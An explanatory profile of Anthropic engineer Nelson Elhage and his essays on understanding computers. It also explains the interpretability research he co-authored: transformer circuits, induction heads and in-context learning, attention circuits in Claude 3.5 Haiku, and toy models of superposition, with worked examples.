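# Nelson Elhage: transformer circuits, superposition, and his writing on understanding AI

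## Who is Nelson Elhage, and what has he written about understanding AI?

Nelson Elhage is a software engineer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. AI researchers know him best as the first-listed author of two papers from Anthropic's interpretability team, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to use a trained neural network's weights and activations to work out which algorithms it runs.

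A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large table of numbers rather than from instructions that somebody wrote. Training sets these numbers, which are called weights. When the trained network runs, it computes an output from an input by multiplying and adding, and the intermediate values are called activations. Anyone with a copy of a model can print every weight and activation, but can understand almost nothing about the model from those numbers alone.

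A team wrote the two papers, so Elhage's own outlook is easier to find in the blog posts, newsletters and notes he wrote alone, most of which are about ordinary software.

### From kernel patches to language models

Elhage started out largely in computer security. His early employer Ksplice sold a way to install updates such as security fixes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, without a reboot. Oracle bought the company, and he stayed on for a time. In 2011 he gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on breaking out of KVM, the Linux system for running virtual machines. He later worked at the payments company Stripe, where he spent years on infrastructure teams and was a founding member of Sorbet, a type checker that finds certain errors in Ruby programs without running them.

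Elhage joined Anthropic in about the spring of 2021. In *Transformers for software engineers*, an April 2022 post on his blog, Made of Bugs, he wrote that he had joined the interpretability team "about a year ago". In a July 2021 newsletter issue, *Some thoughts on GitHub Copilot*, he already described himself as working on language-generation models at Anthropic. One of his first projects there was Garçon, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in *Garcon* as a core piece of the infrastructure behind the company's interpretability research. In 2022 he wrote that Anthropic did not ask strong systems engineers for machine-learning experience, because a shortage of engineering held back its work at least as often as a shortage of machine-learning expertise.

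By mid-2026, Elhage had moved from interpretability to Anthropic's pretraining team. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text.

### The belief that computers can be understood

A year before he joined Anthropic, Elhage set out his attitude to software in *Computers can be understood* (February 2020). He still features the essay on the front page of his blog, where he describes its subject as a key part of his personal philosophy. He claims that "essentially any question I might care to ask" about a computer has a comprehensible answer that a determined person can reach. He grants that nobody understands every layer of a modern web application, from the transistors up to the JavaScript, but he says a person can understand all of the layers to some level of abstraction, and any one of them as deeply as needed.

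Part of his case is that computers are mostly deterministic. Each layer follows rules, and the concepts of the layer below explain most of its behaviour, so someone who keeps investigating never reaches anything inexplicable. Another part is access, since much software is open source, Intel publishes thousands of pages on its processors, and engineers can reverse-engineer the rest by experiment, as Google's Project Zero did with the branch predictor in one generation of Intel chips. He also thinks computer systems tend to have a small core of rules that generates, or at least organises, their many behaviours. His example is bash, the Unix command shell. At first he memorised when to use quotation marks, and then he read about the fixed sequence of phases in which bash expands a command line. He still had many details to learn, but he now had a framework for organising them.

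That last premise is the most important. If a program had no compact core, an engineer could follow every step it takes and still have no explanation shorter than the record of those steps.

Elhage argues that an engineer with a good model of a system can sometimes find the cause of a bug after seeing it once, by reasoning backwards from one crash log to the only lines of code that could have produced it. Solaris engineers he met at Oracle aimed to explain each kernel crash from a single report.

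Elhage admits that a belief that systems are understandable easily turns into a need to understand them. He once wanted to run a single web endpoint on Amazon's Lambda service. He thinks he could have finished in about thirty minutes by copying a tutorial and fiddling with it, but he insisted on understanding each component first. He ended up with thirty documentation tabs and an endpoint that returned errors whatever he tried, and he gave up. On other occasions he spent days isolating a bug in somebody else's library before discovering that a newer version had already fixed it.

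Six days after that essay he published a companion, *Systems that defy detailed understanding* (2020), about cases where digging into the details had been the wrong approach. At Stripe he had investigated database crashes in unfamiliar C++ code when he would usually have done better to make the surrounding system survive a crash. The essay also covers errors in web browsers, sprawling old codebases, and deep learning.

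The deep-learning example came from a sabbatical a few years earlier, when he wrote a program of about 200 lines to learn the Atari game Pong. It would improve for a while, and then its parameters would grow towards infinity. He debugged it on and off for months as a systems engineer would, logging more and more internal quantities in the hope of catching the moment things went wrong. He eventually found the fault, mostly by accident. It was an off-by-one error in how he fed frames into the training step, hidden because the network could still learn something from the misaligned data. "Actually no one really understands why these deep learning systems work," he concluded, and he judged that trying to understand their behaviour too closely was deeply the wrong approach, especially for a novice. He recommended starting from the simplest version that works, changing one small thing at a time,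 and checking the data obsessively.

About a year later, his job was trying to understand neural networks. The contradiction is mild, because the Pong episode concerned a training run that was not working properly, whereas mechanistic interpretability mostly studies trained networks that work well. Another passage in the same essay raises a harder problem for the field. It describes codebases that grow so fast and under so much pressure that they lose nearly all internal logic. Elhage calls them "big balls of mud," a phrase he takes from the engineer Will Larson. Their features work almost by chance, through particular interactions between distant parts. Elhage does not compare neural networks with such codebases, but the comparison is natural, because training rewards a network for good predictions and does not directly reward tidy internals. Nobody can settle from first principles whether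 trained networks are this disorganized throughout, but if they are, a complete trace of one will not reduce to anything a person could learn.

For muddy systems, he recommends experimenting on the running program and treating any mental model as a source of hypotheses to test. He returned to this theme in April 2025 on Nelson writes, his site for personal notes, in a piece about the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does". He prefers to read the slogan as a reminder to focus on what a system actually does rather than what its designers intended. When debugging, he suggests asking whether a component really logs a message or is only supposed to.

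### A transformer as a programmer would write it

The transformer is the design behind GPT-3, Claude and nearly every other large language model. Elhage's *Transformers for software engineers* explains it to people who know programming but not machine learning. He writes out a nearly complete transformer in the programming language Rust, using GPT-3's dimensions, and intends the code to be read rather than run.

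From the outside, the model is a function that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,000 entries in his version). For each position in the sequence, the model returns 50,000 scores, called logits, one for every token that might come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. To generate text, a program draws a token from the probabilities at the last position, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

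Inside, the model keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. In GPT-3 that vector has 12,288 entries. Interpretability researchers call it the residual stream, and Elhage thinks of it as an "opaque data structure" with two operations:

- **Query:** take the dot product of the state with some other vector, which means multiplying the two entry by entry and summing the results. The answer is a single number.
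- **Update:** add another vector to the state.

For example, if the state is (2, −1, 3) and the query is (1, 0, 1), their dot product is 2 + 0 + 3 = 5. Adding the update (0, 4, 0) changes the state to (2, 3, 3), but the dot product is still 5 because the update is perpendicular to the query. Different parts of a model can therefore write to one shared vector without interfering with each other, as long as they use perpendicular directions.

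Each layer adds to the state rather than replacing it. There is also no reason to expect a single number in the vector, such as the 57th, to mean something by itself. Elhage says that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture or the training singles out a particular coordinate system. Directions carry the information, which is why he hides the individual numbers behind the two operations.

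The embedding is a lookup table that supplies each token's starting vector. Next come 96 blocks, each made of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, an older kind of network). After the last block, the unembedding holds one query vector for each entry in the vocabulary, and the result of each query is that entry's logit.

Attention is the only step that moves information from one position to another. Each of GPT-3's attention layers contains 96 attention heads, which work in parallel and sum their results. For every position, a head computes three short vectors of 128 numbers from the state: a query vector q, a key k and a value v. To work out what to add at position *i*, it does the following:

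1. For position *i* and each earlier position *j*, it computes a score, the dot product qᵢ · kⱼ.
2. It applies softmax to the scores, which gives weights aᵢⱼ that sum to 1.
3. It forms the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ.
4. It multiplies that sum by an output matrix, which expands it from 128 numbers back to 12,288, and adds the result to the state at position *i*.

Elhage compares the query, key and value matrices to what programmers call accessors, which pull a few attributes out of the opaque state, and the output matrix to a setter, which stores the result. He points out that the query matrix interacts directly only with the key matrix, and the value matrix only with the output matrix. The 2021 framework paper builds on this split. He also writes out a version of a head that fuses each pair into a single function. He offers it only as a tool for thought, since at GPT-3's dimensions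 it would need roughly 1,900 times as many multiplications.

The post also points out that most of the computation in GPT-3's attention heads did not grow quadratically with input length, although attention is often called quadratic because it compares every position with every other. By Elhage's count, one head needs 2*dn*(2*D* + *n*) multiplications, where *d* is the head size (128), *D* the length of the state vector (12,288) and *n* the number of tokens. GPT-3 handled 2,048 tokens at a time, so the quadratic part was only about 8 per cent of the total. That share rises with longer inputs, and would be about 80 per cent at 100,000 tokens and the same width.

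An MLP layer works on each position separately. GPT-3 has 49,152 neurons in each of these layers, about 4.7 million in total. Elhage defines a neuron by two vectors, one for reading and one for writing. The neuron uses its read vector to get a number from the state, then passes that number through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. It multiplies its write vector by the result and adds that to the state. With ReLU, a neuron that reads 1.5 adds 1.5 times its write vector, and one that reads −0.7 adds nothing. Each neuron is very simple, and any complexity in the layer comes from adding up the outputs of thousands of them.

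Elhage notes that he leaves out the mechanism that encodes word order, a normalisation step that keeps training stable, and constant offsets called biases. His code also skips a standard rescaling of the attention scores, which he doesn't mention. These omissions don't change the overall picture, though a working model needs at least the word-order mechanism and the normalisation step.

### Reverse-engineering without source code

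Elhage uses an analogy from his earlier trade to explain what his team was doing with such models. He writes that this kind of interpretability is in some ways like reverse-engineering a large unknown binary, a compiled program whose source code the investigator doesn't have. The investigator can step through the model's execution and see the weights and activations at every point, but lacks a higher-level description, with names for things and algorithms a person can follow, that would help people predict what the model will do. Ideally, he says, the team would be able to describe in detail the algorithms that run inside the model's parameters.

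The analogy works well for access but less well for what there is to find. A reverse engineer can count on a binary having had source code, with functions and variable names that someone chose for human readers, but nobody wrote a trained network. Elhage's own test, whether the recovered description helps people predict behaviour, is useful here because it does not assume that such an original exists.

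He also names a specific obstacle, which is that transformers may represent far more features than they have dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activation space. A space of 12,288 dimensions has room for exactly 12,288 directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and his colleagues suspected that transformers use these extra directions to hold more features, which adds some noise because a query for one feature also picks up a little of many others. Five months later, the team gave the idea a full treatment under the name superposition.

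Elhage commented briefly on the team's progress in the preface to *Two reasons Kubernetes is so complex*, a newsletter issue of January 2022. He called the team's first paper "really great (if really early!) progress" towards understanding GPT-3 and similar models, and warned that few people outside machine learning would want to read it. The team he left has since moved closer to practical use. As of May 2026, Anthropic says the team's techniques make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning in real models.

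Elhage's personal notes from March 2024 to February 2026 contain no forecast of AI progress and no estimate of the risk from AI. His newsletter, Musings on computer systems, is almost entirely about computer systems.

### Building software with Claude

He has written at more length about his experience using these models. In *Building personal software with Claude* (January 2025), he says he kept his notes in the application Obsidian and sometimes edited them in Emacs, a programmable text editor, through an add-on package. As the collection grew, the package became so slow that opening a note could freeze the editor for a minute or more. He planned to rewrite the slow part in Rust himself and tried Claude on a whim, expecting something a little better than a search engine for documentation.

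He uploaded the package, about 1,000 lines of Emacs Lisp, and asked for a Rust version of the slow function. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked out the 200 or so relevant lines, designed a data format to connect the two programs and wrote about 150 lines of Rust, which compiled and worked the first time. After a second request, it wrote the Emacs code. He noticed one bug in that code, a doubled # in front of tags. The project took about an afternoon. In one case he measured, the running time fell from 90 seconds to about 15 milliseconds, a factor of 6,000.

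Elhage is describing one afternoon's experience with a small program, and he works for the company that makes Claude. He also says he never checked how closely the Rust version matched the original, because he would not care until a bug bothered him.

While drafting the post, he noticed his amazement turning into something close to boredom. He felt he should have expected the result, and he questioned how impressive it was, since the task was essentially a translation and the projects he works on run to hundreds of thousands or millions of lines. He decided that being awed and playing it down were both valid reactions. What the model had just done would have sounded like science fiction two or three years earlier, but it also continued a trend that insiders had predicted. He thought that rapid, steady improvement leaves people permanently caught between those two reactions.

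In January 2025, he said that models fell well short of expert human performance and were not yet able to "do my job". By late 2026, models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies.

Elhage had long thought that code is easy to produce and that the valuable part is understanding what it does, why, and what to write next. He credits the computer scientist Peter Naur's paper on programming as theory-building as one of the first he knows of to capture this idea. He expected language models to widen the gap between producing code and understanding it, at least in the short term. Anyone could now generate thousands of lines for a few cents, but no human would understand them, and the models were still worse at debugging, redesigning and maintaining code than at producing it. He therefore expected insight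 and good design to become more valuable, and thought it might make sense to write modules that are easy to throw away and have a later model rewrite them from scratch.

Elhage's own habits had already changed since 2020, when he urged programmers to read the source code of everything they depend on. With Claude, he split the work at points where he could inspect the output. If the Rust program was wrong, he planned to handle it by writing a test case for the failure and asking Claude for a fix, "rather than by digging into the guts myself".

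## How do attention heads work together inside a transformer?

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) separates each attention head's query and key matrices, which determine where the head attends, from its value and output matrices, which determine what it outputs. The paper uses this separation to rewrite very small transformers as sums of terms that a person can read.

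Their models have zero, one or two layers, typically with 12 heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 numbers. The team leaves biases and normalisation out of the algebra, which changes little because both can mostly be folded into neighbouring weights. The models also have no MLP layers, which is a far bigger simplification because those layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

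### Zero layers: a table of word pairs

A transformer with no layers embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. Write the current token as t, a list of 50,000 zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. The embedding matrix W_E turns t into a vector of 768 numbers, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns that vector into 50,000 logits:

logits = W_U W_E t

The product W_U W_E is a table with a column for each current token and a row for each possible next token. Nothing moves information between positions, so the model can at best learn how often each token follows another. For instance, the entry in the "Barack" column and "Obama" row should be high. The full table has 2.5 billion entries, but the model stores it in two matrices of about 38 million numbers each, so it can only approximate the table.

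Every larger transformer contains the same term, because the residual stream carries each embedding past all the layers to the output. In these models, the term tends to cover word pairs that more general rules miss.

### One layer: two tables for each head

Call the starting vector at position *i* xᵢ, which equals W_E tᵢ. A head adds the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ to it, where aᵢⱼ is the attention from position *i* to position *j*, and W_OV is the output matrix times the value matrix. After one layer of heads, the logits are:

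logitsᵢ = W_U (xᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ)

Here *h* runs over the heads, each with its own attention weights and its own W_OV. Multiplying out the bracket gives:

logitsᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (W_U W_OV W_E) tⱼ

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion, because each term follows one route from an input token to the output. The term for the route that skips the heads is the word-pair table, and every other route passes through exactly one head.

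The matrix W_U W_OV W_E is the head's OV circuit. For each earlier token, it lists how much attending to that token raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. The attention weights come from a separate matrix. The head's attention score for positions *i* and *j* is the dot product of the query at *i* and the key at *j*, which equals tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E) tⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. The matrix in parentheses is the QK circuit, which lists how strongly each current token attends to each earlier one.

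Softmax is the only step here that is not simple multiplication and addition. To get around it, the team imagines running the model twice, once to record the attention weights and once with those weights frozen. In the frozen run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so it makes sense to study the two circuits separately.

Together, the tables describe three-token patterns that the team calls skip-trigrams. Each consists of an earlier token, a gap, the current token and the next one. A head that helps with "keep … in mind" has a high QK entry for "in" attending to "keep" and a high OV entry from "keep" to "mind". Another learned pattern links "Israel" and a later "K" to "nes", as in Knesset, Israel's parliament.

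This arrangement leads to predictable mistakes, because neither table connects the current token to the next one. Suppose a single head handles both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Then "in" and "at" both attend to "keep", and "keep" promotes both "mind" and "bay". If "in" gives "keep" 0.8 of its attention and both OV entries are 3, the head adds 2.4 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay", so it can't promote "keep … in mind" without also promoting "keep … in bay". The team saw such bugs often, though it did not measure how much they hurt the model's predictions, and other heads may partly cancel them. This mistake is minor, but a researcher can predict it from the weights before seeing the model make it.

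### Which heads copy?

Most heads in the one-layer models devote much of their capacity to copying, which means that when they attend to a token, they make that token more likely to come next. The team used eigenvalues to detect copying automatically. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. If M is an OV circuit and λ is positive, v is a weighted group of tokens that raises its own logits. For example, plural words might make other plural words more likely. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, while a copying head should have mostly positive ones. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were clearly copying, which agreed with what the researchers saw by reading the tables directly.

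Positive eigenvalues are good evidence that a head copies, but they don't prove it. Eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the matrix's diagonal, so positive ones guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average. For example, with a two-token vocabulary, the matrix with rows (4, 2) and (−3, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet the second token lowers its own logit by 1.

The team says there is "no longer any algorithmic mystery" in its one-layer models, but compares this to understanding a large database. Each head has tables with 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to hold in mind. Later researchers have tried shorter descriptions. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, a 2025 paper, uses rules similar to skip-trigrams, but they relate learned features instead of tokens.

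### Two layers: building an induction head

In a model with a second layer, an earlier head's output can feed into a later head's queries, keys or values, which the team calls Q-, K- and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change which tokens the later head attends to. V-composition moves information in two steps, so the pair acts as one "virtual" head whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices.

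In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, most heads composed very little, and removing the virtual heads made little difference to the loss. The important link was K-composition between one first-layer head, which mainly attends to the previous token, and several second-layer heads. The original diagram of these links contained a mistake because the team's software reordered a product of matrices to save time, which is valid for eigenvalues but not for the measure of size it was computing. Chris Olah, who led the project, later published a correction. The main link remained, but two of the second-layer heads also turned out to rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

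Those second-layer heads are induction heads, which continue a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying whatever came after it. A one-layer model cannot do this in general, because a head's score depends only on the current token and the token it might attend to. An induction head also needs information about the token before that one, which another head has to supply.

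Take the text "red fox saw a red", with one token per word:

1. In the first layer, the previous-token head copies each token one place forward. Position 2 now holds "fox" and, in other directions of the same vector, "preceded by red". Position 3 holds "saw" and "preceded by fox", position 4 holds "a" and "preceded by saw", and position 5 holds "red" and "preceded by a".
2. In the second layer, the induction head at position 5 makes its query from "red". It makes its keys from the "preceded by" information, so only position 2 matches.
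3. Suppose the match scores 6 and the other four positions score 0. Softmax then gives position 2 a weight of e⁶ / (e⁶ + 4), or about 0.99.
4. The OV circuit copies the token at position 2 itself, which raises the logit of "fox".

The same weights work for any pair of tokens, so "red fox" doesn't need to have appeared in the training data. When there is no match, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

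The team tested this account on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. If the theory is right, the part of the QK circuit that passes through the previous-token head should match tokens that are alike, and the OV circuit should copy, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. The team checked the weights and found that both did for every induction head. The researchers had picked these heads for their large K-composition, but that doesn't guarantee positive eigenvalues, so the check is not circular.

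Induction heads can also form in another way. There is evidence that in GPT-2, which adds position information to the residual stream, an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position. The later head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there.

According to the contribution statement, Olah discovered induction heads and drafted the article, and he and Nanda analysed the small attention-only models. Elhage trained those models, ran many of the earlier experiments behind the analysis and built Garçon with help from colleagues. He also found evidence of neurons that seem to do "memory management". Their write vectors point largely opposite to their read vectors, so they erase information that an earlier layer left in the residual stream. This finding helped shape the paper's description of the stream as a communication channel with limited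 capacity.

The framework leaves out the MLP layers and their neurons. Freezing attention makes a head linear, but nothing similar works for an MLP neuron, so the team can't multiply through its nonlinear function. Heads in ordinary transformers also exchange information with MLP layers, so the method explains less than the one-third of parameters outside the MLP layers. The team expected progress to depend on neurons with individual meanings, but they had found few because most neurons respond to several unrelated things.

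### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

In-context learning is when a model uses information from earlier in a text to predict what comes later more accurately, with no change to its weights. Three months after the framework, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

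They measure in-context learning by how much the model's average loss falls from the 50th token of a text to the 500th. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so a fall of 0.4 means that the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5).

This ability appears abruptly. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, the fall in loss grows from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and stays there. In large models, this window comes only 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training. Induction heads form in the same window, and the overall training loss shows a visible bump. One-layer models show none of these changes. When tested on the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models after the change were better at finishing a later "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first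 "Mrs Potter". An induction head would cause that error, because each earlier "Mrs" had led to "Dursley".

Ordinary text offers many opportunities for this kind of copying. At 31.7 per cent of positions in the training data for *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, a 2025 experiment, a model could have found the correct token by copying from an earlier match.

Two things that appear together may still have a common cause. Perhaps the models learn at this point to compose layers in general, and induction heads are only one result. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture. In an ordinary transformer, the key at position *j* describes the token there. In their "smeared key" models, each head can blend it with the key from the position before:

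new kⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

Training sets the number s, between 0 and 1, for each head. Smeared keys give a single head access to the preceding token without the help of a previous-token head. One-layer models with smeared keys went through the abrupt change, and two-layer models with them went through it earlier than usual. Elhage built these models, collected their data and analyzed it, and he was one of three people who drafted the paper. Olsson carried out most of the project's other experiments.

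The most direct evidence comes from ablation, which means removing a part and measuring what happens. The team set one head's output to zero at a time while holding the attention patterns fixed. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. With MLP layers present the result is harder to interpret, since removing a head can disturb neurons that have no real role in the task. The team ran no ablations on its full-scale models, where the cost rises faster than model size, and it had only about 15 snapshots of each one's training, against 200 for each small model. It graded its own evidence accordingly:

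| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The paper also gives examples from its 13-billion-parameter model, where some heads that copied repeated random tokens did more abstract matching too. One attended to the corresponding word in English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another handled invented lines such as "April frog: 0" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. These heads show that induction can be flexible, but a few chosen examples don't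 establish how much of a large model's learning works this way.

An outside experiment supports the mechanism but shows that the simple induction rule is incomplete. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described replacing heads in a two-layer model with idealised versions. A perfect previous-token pattern recovered 99 per cent of the increase in loss that removing the real head would cause. For the induction head, a simple induction rule recovered about 65 per cent, and matching on two preceding tokens added another 10 percentage points.

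### Other heads matter more for few-shot tasks

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues deliberately chose the broader measure.

Researchers had meanwhile found heads that work differently. If a prompt lists countries with their capitals, certain heads produce a vector that represents the task, and adding that vector to a prompt without useful examples can make the model perform the task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* introduced these vectors in 2023 and reported that some of the heads with strong effects did not behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

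Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model ten examples of a task, then a new case, and measured accuracy after disabling heads. Because the two types overlap somewhat in behaviour, Yin and Steinhardt also disabled induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, this reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling heads at random. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

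By the 2022 paper's measure, the ranking reversed in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap was smaller in larger models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports both parts of this pattern again, and also finds that induction heads matter more as the model reads further into a text. The 2022 measurements can therefore be correct, but the broad hypothesis is false if "in-context learning" means learning tasks from examples.

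Induction heads may help function-vector heads develop. In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt followed, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with strong induction behaviour and lost it, while no head changed from function-vector to induction behaviour. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone, but they didn't test whether function-vector heads would still form if induction were blocked during training.

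The missing MLP layers also matter for copying. In tests on small open models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares removing the top induction head with removing the MLP block in the same layer. In a 70-million-parameter model, removing the head cut a copying score by 1.41, and removing the MLP block cut it by 2.16. The comparison is uneven because an MLP block is much larger than one head, but the result rules out attention doing the copying alone.

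### Attention circuits in a production model

Researchers can apply the framework's algebra to large models by expanding a head's attention score in terms of features rather than tokens. The residual stream at each position is approximately a sum of feature vectors, so the score is a sum of interactions between features at the current position and features at the earlier one. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a publicly released model, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another, had treated attention patterns as given and so could not explain why a head attended to a particular position.

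One of their prompts reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". As in the two-layer model, earlier heads copy information about "Aunt" onto the "Sally" that follows it, and later heads at the second "Aunt" attend to "Sally". But the matching is less literal, because the earlier heads respond to a first name that follows a title, and the later ones attend both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature on the key side only, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads for this effect, perhaps because other heads compensate when one stops attending. When they froze the remaining heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough.

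In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found an induction head that works on rhyme in the same model. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" and predicts another line break. Its QK circuit matches the "ee" sound, while its OV circuit copies the line break as it would for a literal repetition. This supports, at least for this head, a guess from 2022 that abstract induction heads use the basic mechanism on richer features.

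Other heads have less clearly defined roles. One early head does three unrelated jobs: it links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, joins the pieces of long words, and attends from one line break to an earlier one. Its attention on years is strong only for 1000 to 1986, an odd limit that the team discovered only by trying every year.

Another head tends to attend to the item that does not belong. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, though one is foreign. In 98 per cent of cases, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the country's own cities. On ordinary text the rule was much harder to recognise. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a". The researchers traced this to an earlier head that had copied information about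 Zambia onto "a", where the later head's key picked it up. Induction heads are built through the same process, K-composition. The researchers still consider the later head only partly understood.

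## Why does one neuron respond to several unrelated things?

The neurons that the 2021 framework left out are mostly polysemantic, meaning each responds to several unrelated features. In a vision model, for example, one neuron might respond to both dog snouts and car doors. Such neurons make circuits hard to read because a weight between two of them could connect any of several features.

One explanation is superposition, the idea in Elhage's April 2022 blog post that a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Some neurons must then help represent several features. Earlier researchers had suggested something similar for word embeddings, but nobody had clearly demonstrated it in a neural network until *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which used networks small enough to understand completely. Chris Olah suggested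 the toy model, and Elhage ran the basic experiments.

### Five features in two dimensions

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so nobody can count how many it has stored. The team avoided this problem by inventing the features. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

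h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column *i* of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stores feature *i*. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with that same direction, adds a bias bᵢ and applies ReLU. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ that the team chooses for each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Importance represents how much a feature would help a real network's predictions. With five features of different importance and only two dimensions, the result depends on sparsity:

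- **Always present (S = 0):** the two most important features get perpendicular directions, and the network drops the other three.
- **80 per cent sparsity:** the four most important features form two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. The network drops the fifth.
- **90 per cent sparsity:** the network stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

A linear model, which is the same network without the ReLU, keeps only the two most important features at every sparsity level.

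To see why the ReLU matters, consider inputs in which a single feature *i* is active with value 1. Their contribution to the loss is:

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

The left-hand sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The right-hand sum measures the error from interference, where feature *j* appears to be present although only *i* is. ReLU turns negative readings into zero, so features that point away from each other cause no error on these inputs. In a linear model, a negative false reading adds as much error as a positive one, and storing more than m features is never worthwhile.

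When five features are represented by unit vectors in a regular pentagon, an active feature produces false readings of 0.31 on its two neighbours and −0.81 on the two features farthest from it. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a slightly negative bias reduces the positive ones. The bias also weakens the true reading, so the network learns slightly longer vectors to compensate.

This filtering works less well when several features are active at once, which is why sparsity matters. If five independent features are each present 10 per cent of the time, 59 per cent of inputs contain none of them, 33 per cent contain exactly one, and only 8 per cent contain two or more.

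### When does sharing a dimension pay?

The smallest case, with two equally important features and one dimension, can be worked out by hand. Each feature is present with probability p = 1 − S, independently of the other, and when present, its value is uniform between 0 and 1.

Suppose the network stores one feature perfectly and always guesses the other's mean, p/2. The expected squared error is the variance of the missing feature:

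p/3 − p²/4

Now suppose it stores both, with weights +1 and −1 and zero bias. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Both are correct unless both features are present. If their values are 0.8 and 0.3, h is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3, the smaller value. The square of the smaller of two uniform random numbers averages 1/6, and there are two errors, so the expected cost is:

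p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3

Sharing gives a lower loss than storing one feature when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, or when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is about 0.031 for storing one feature and 0.003 for sharing. This compares two fixed solutions, and training may find better weights and biases than either.

Without the ReLU, sharing gains nothing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar case in which features are either on or off. The best linear readout of h explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The two unexplained halves add up to the full variance of one feature, as much as dropping one feature would lose.

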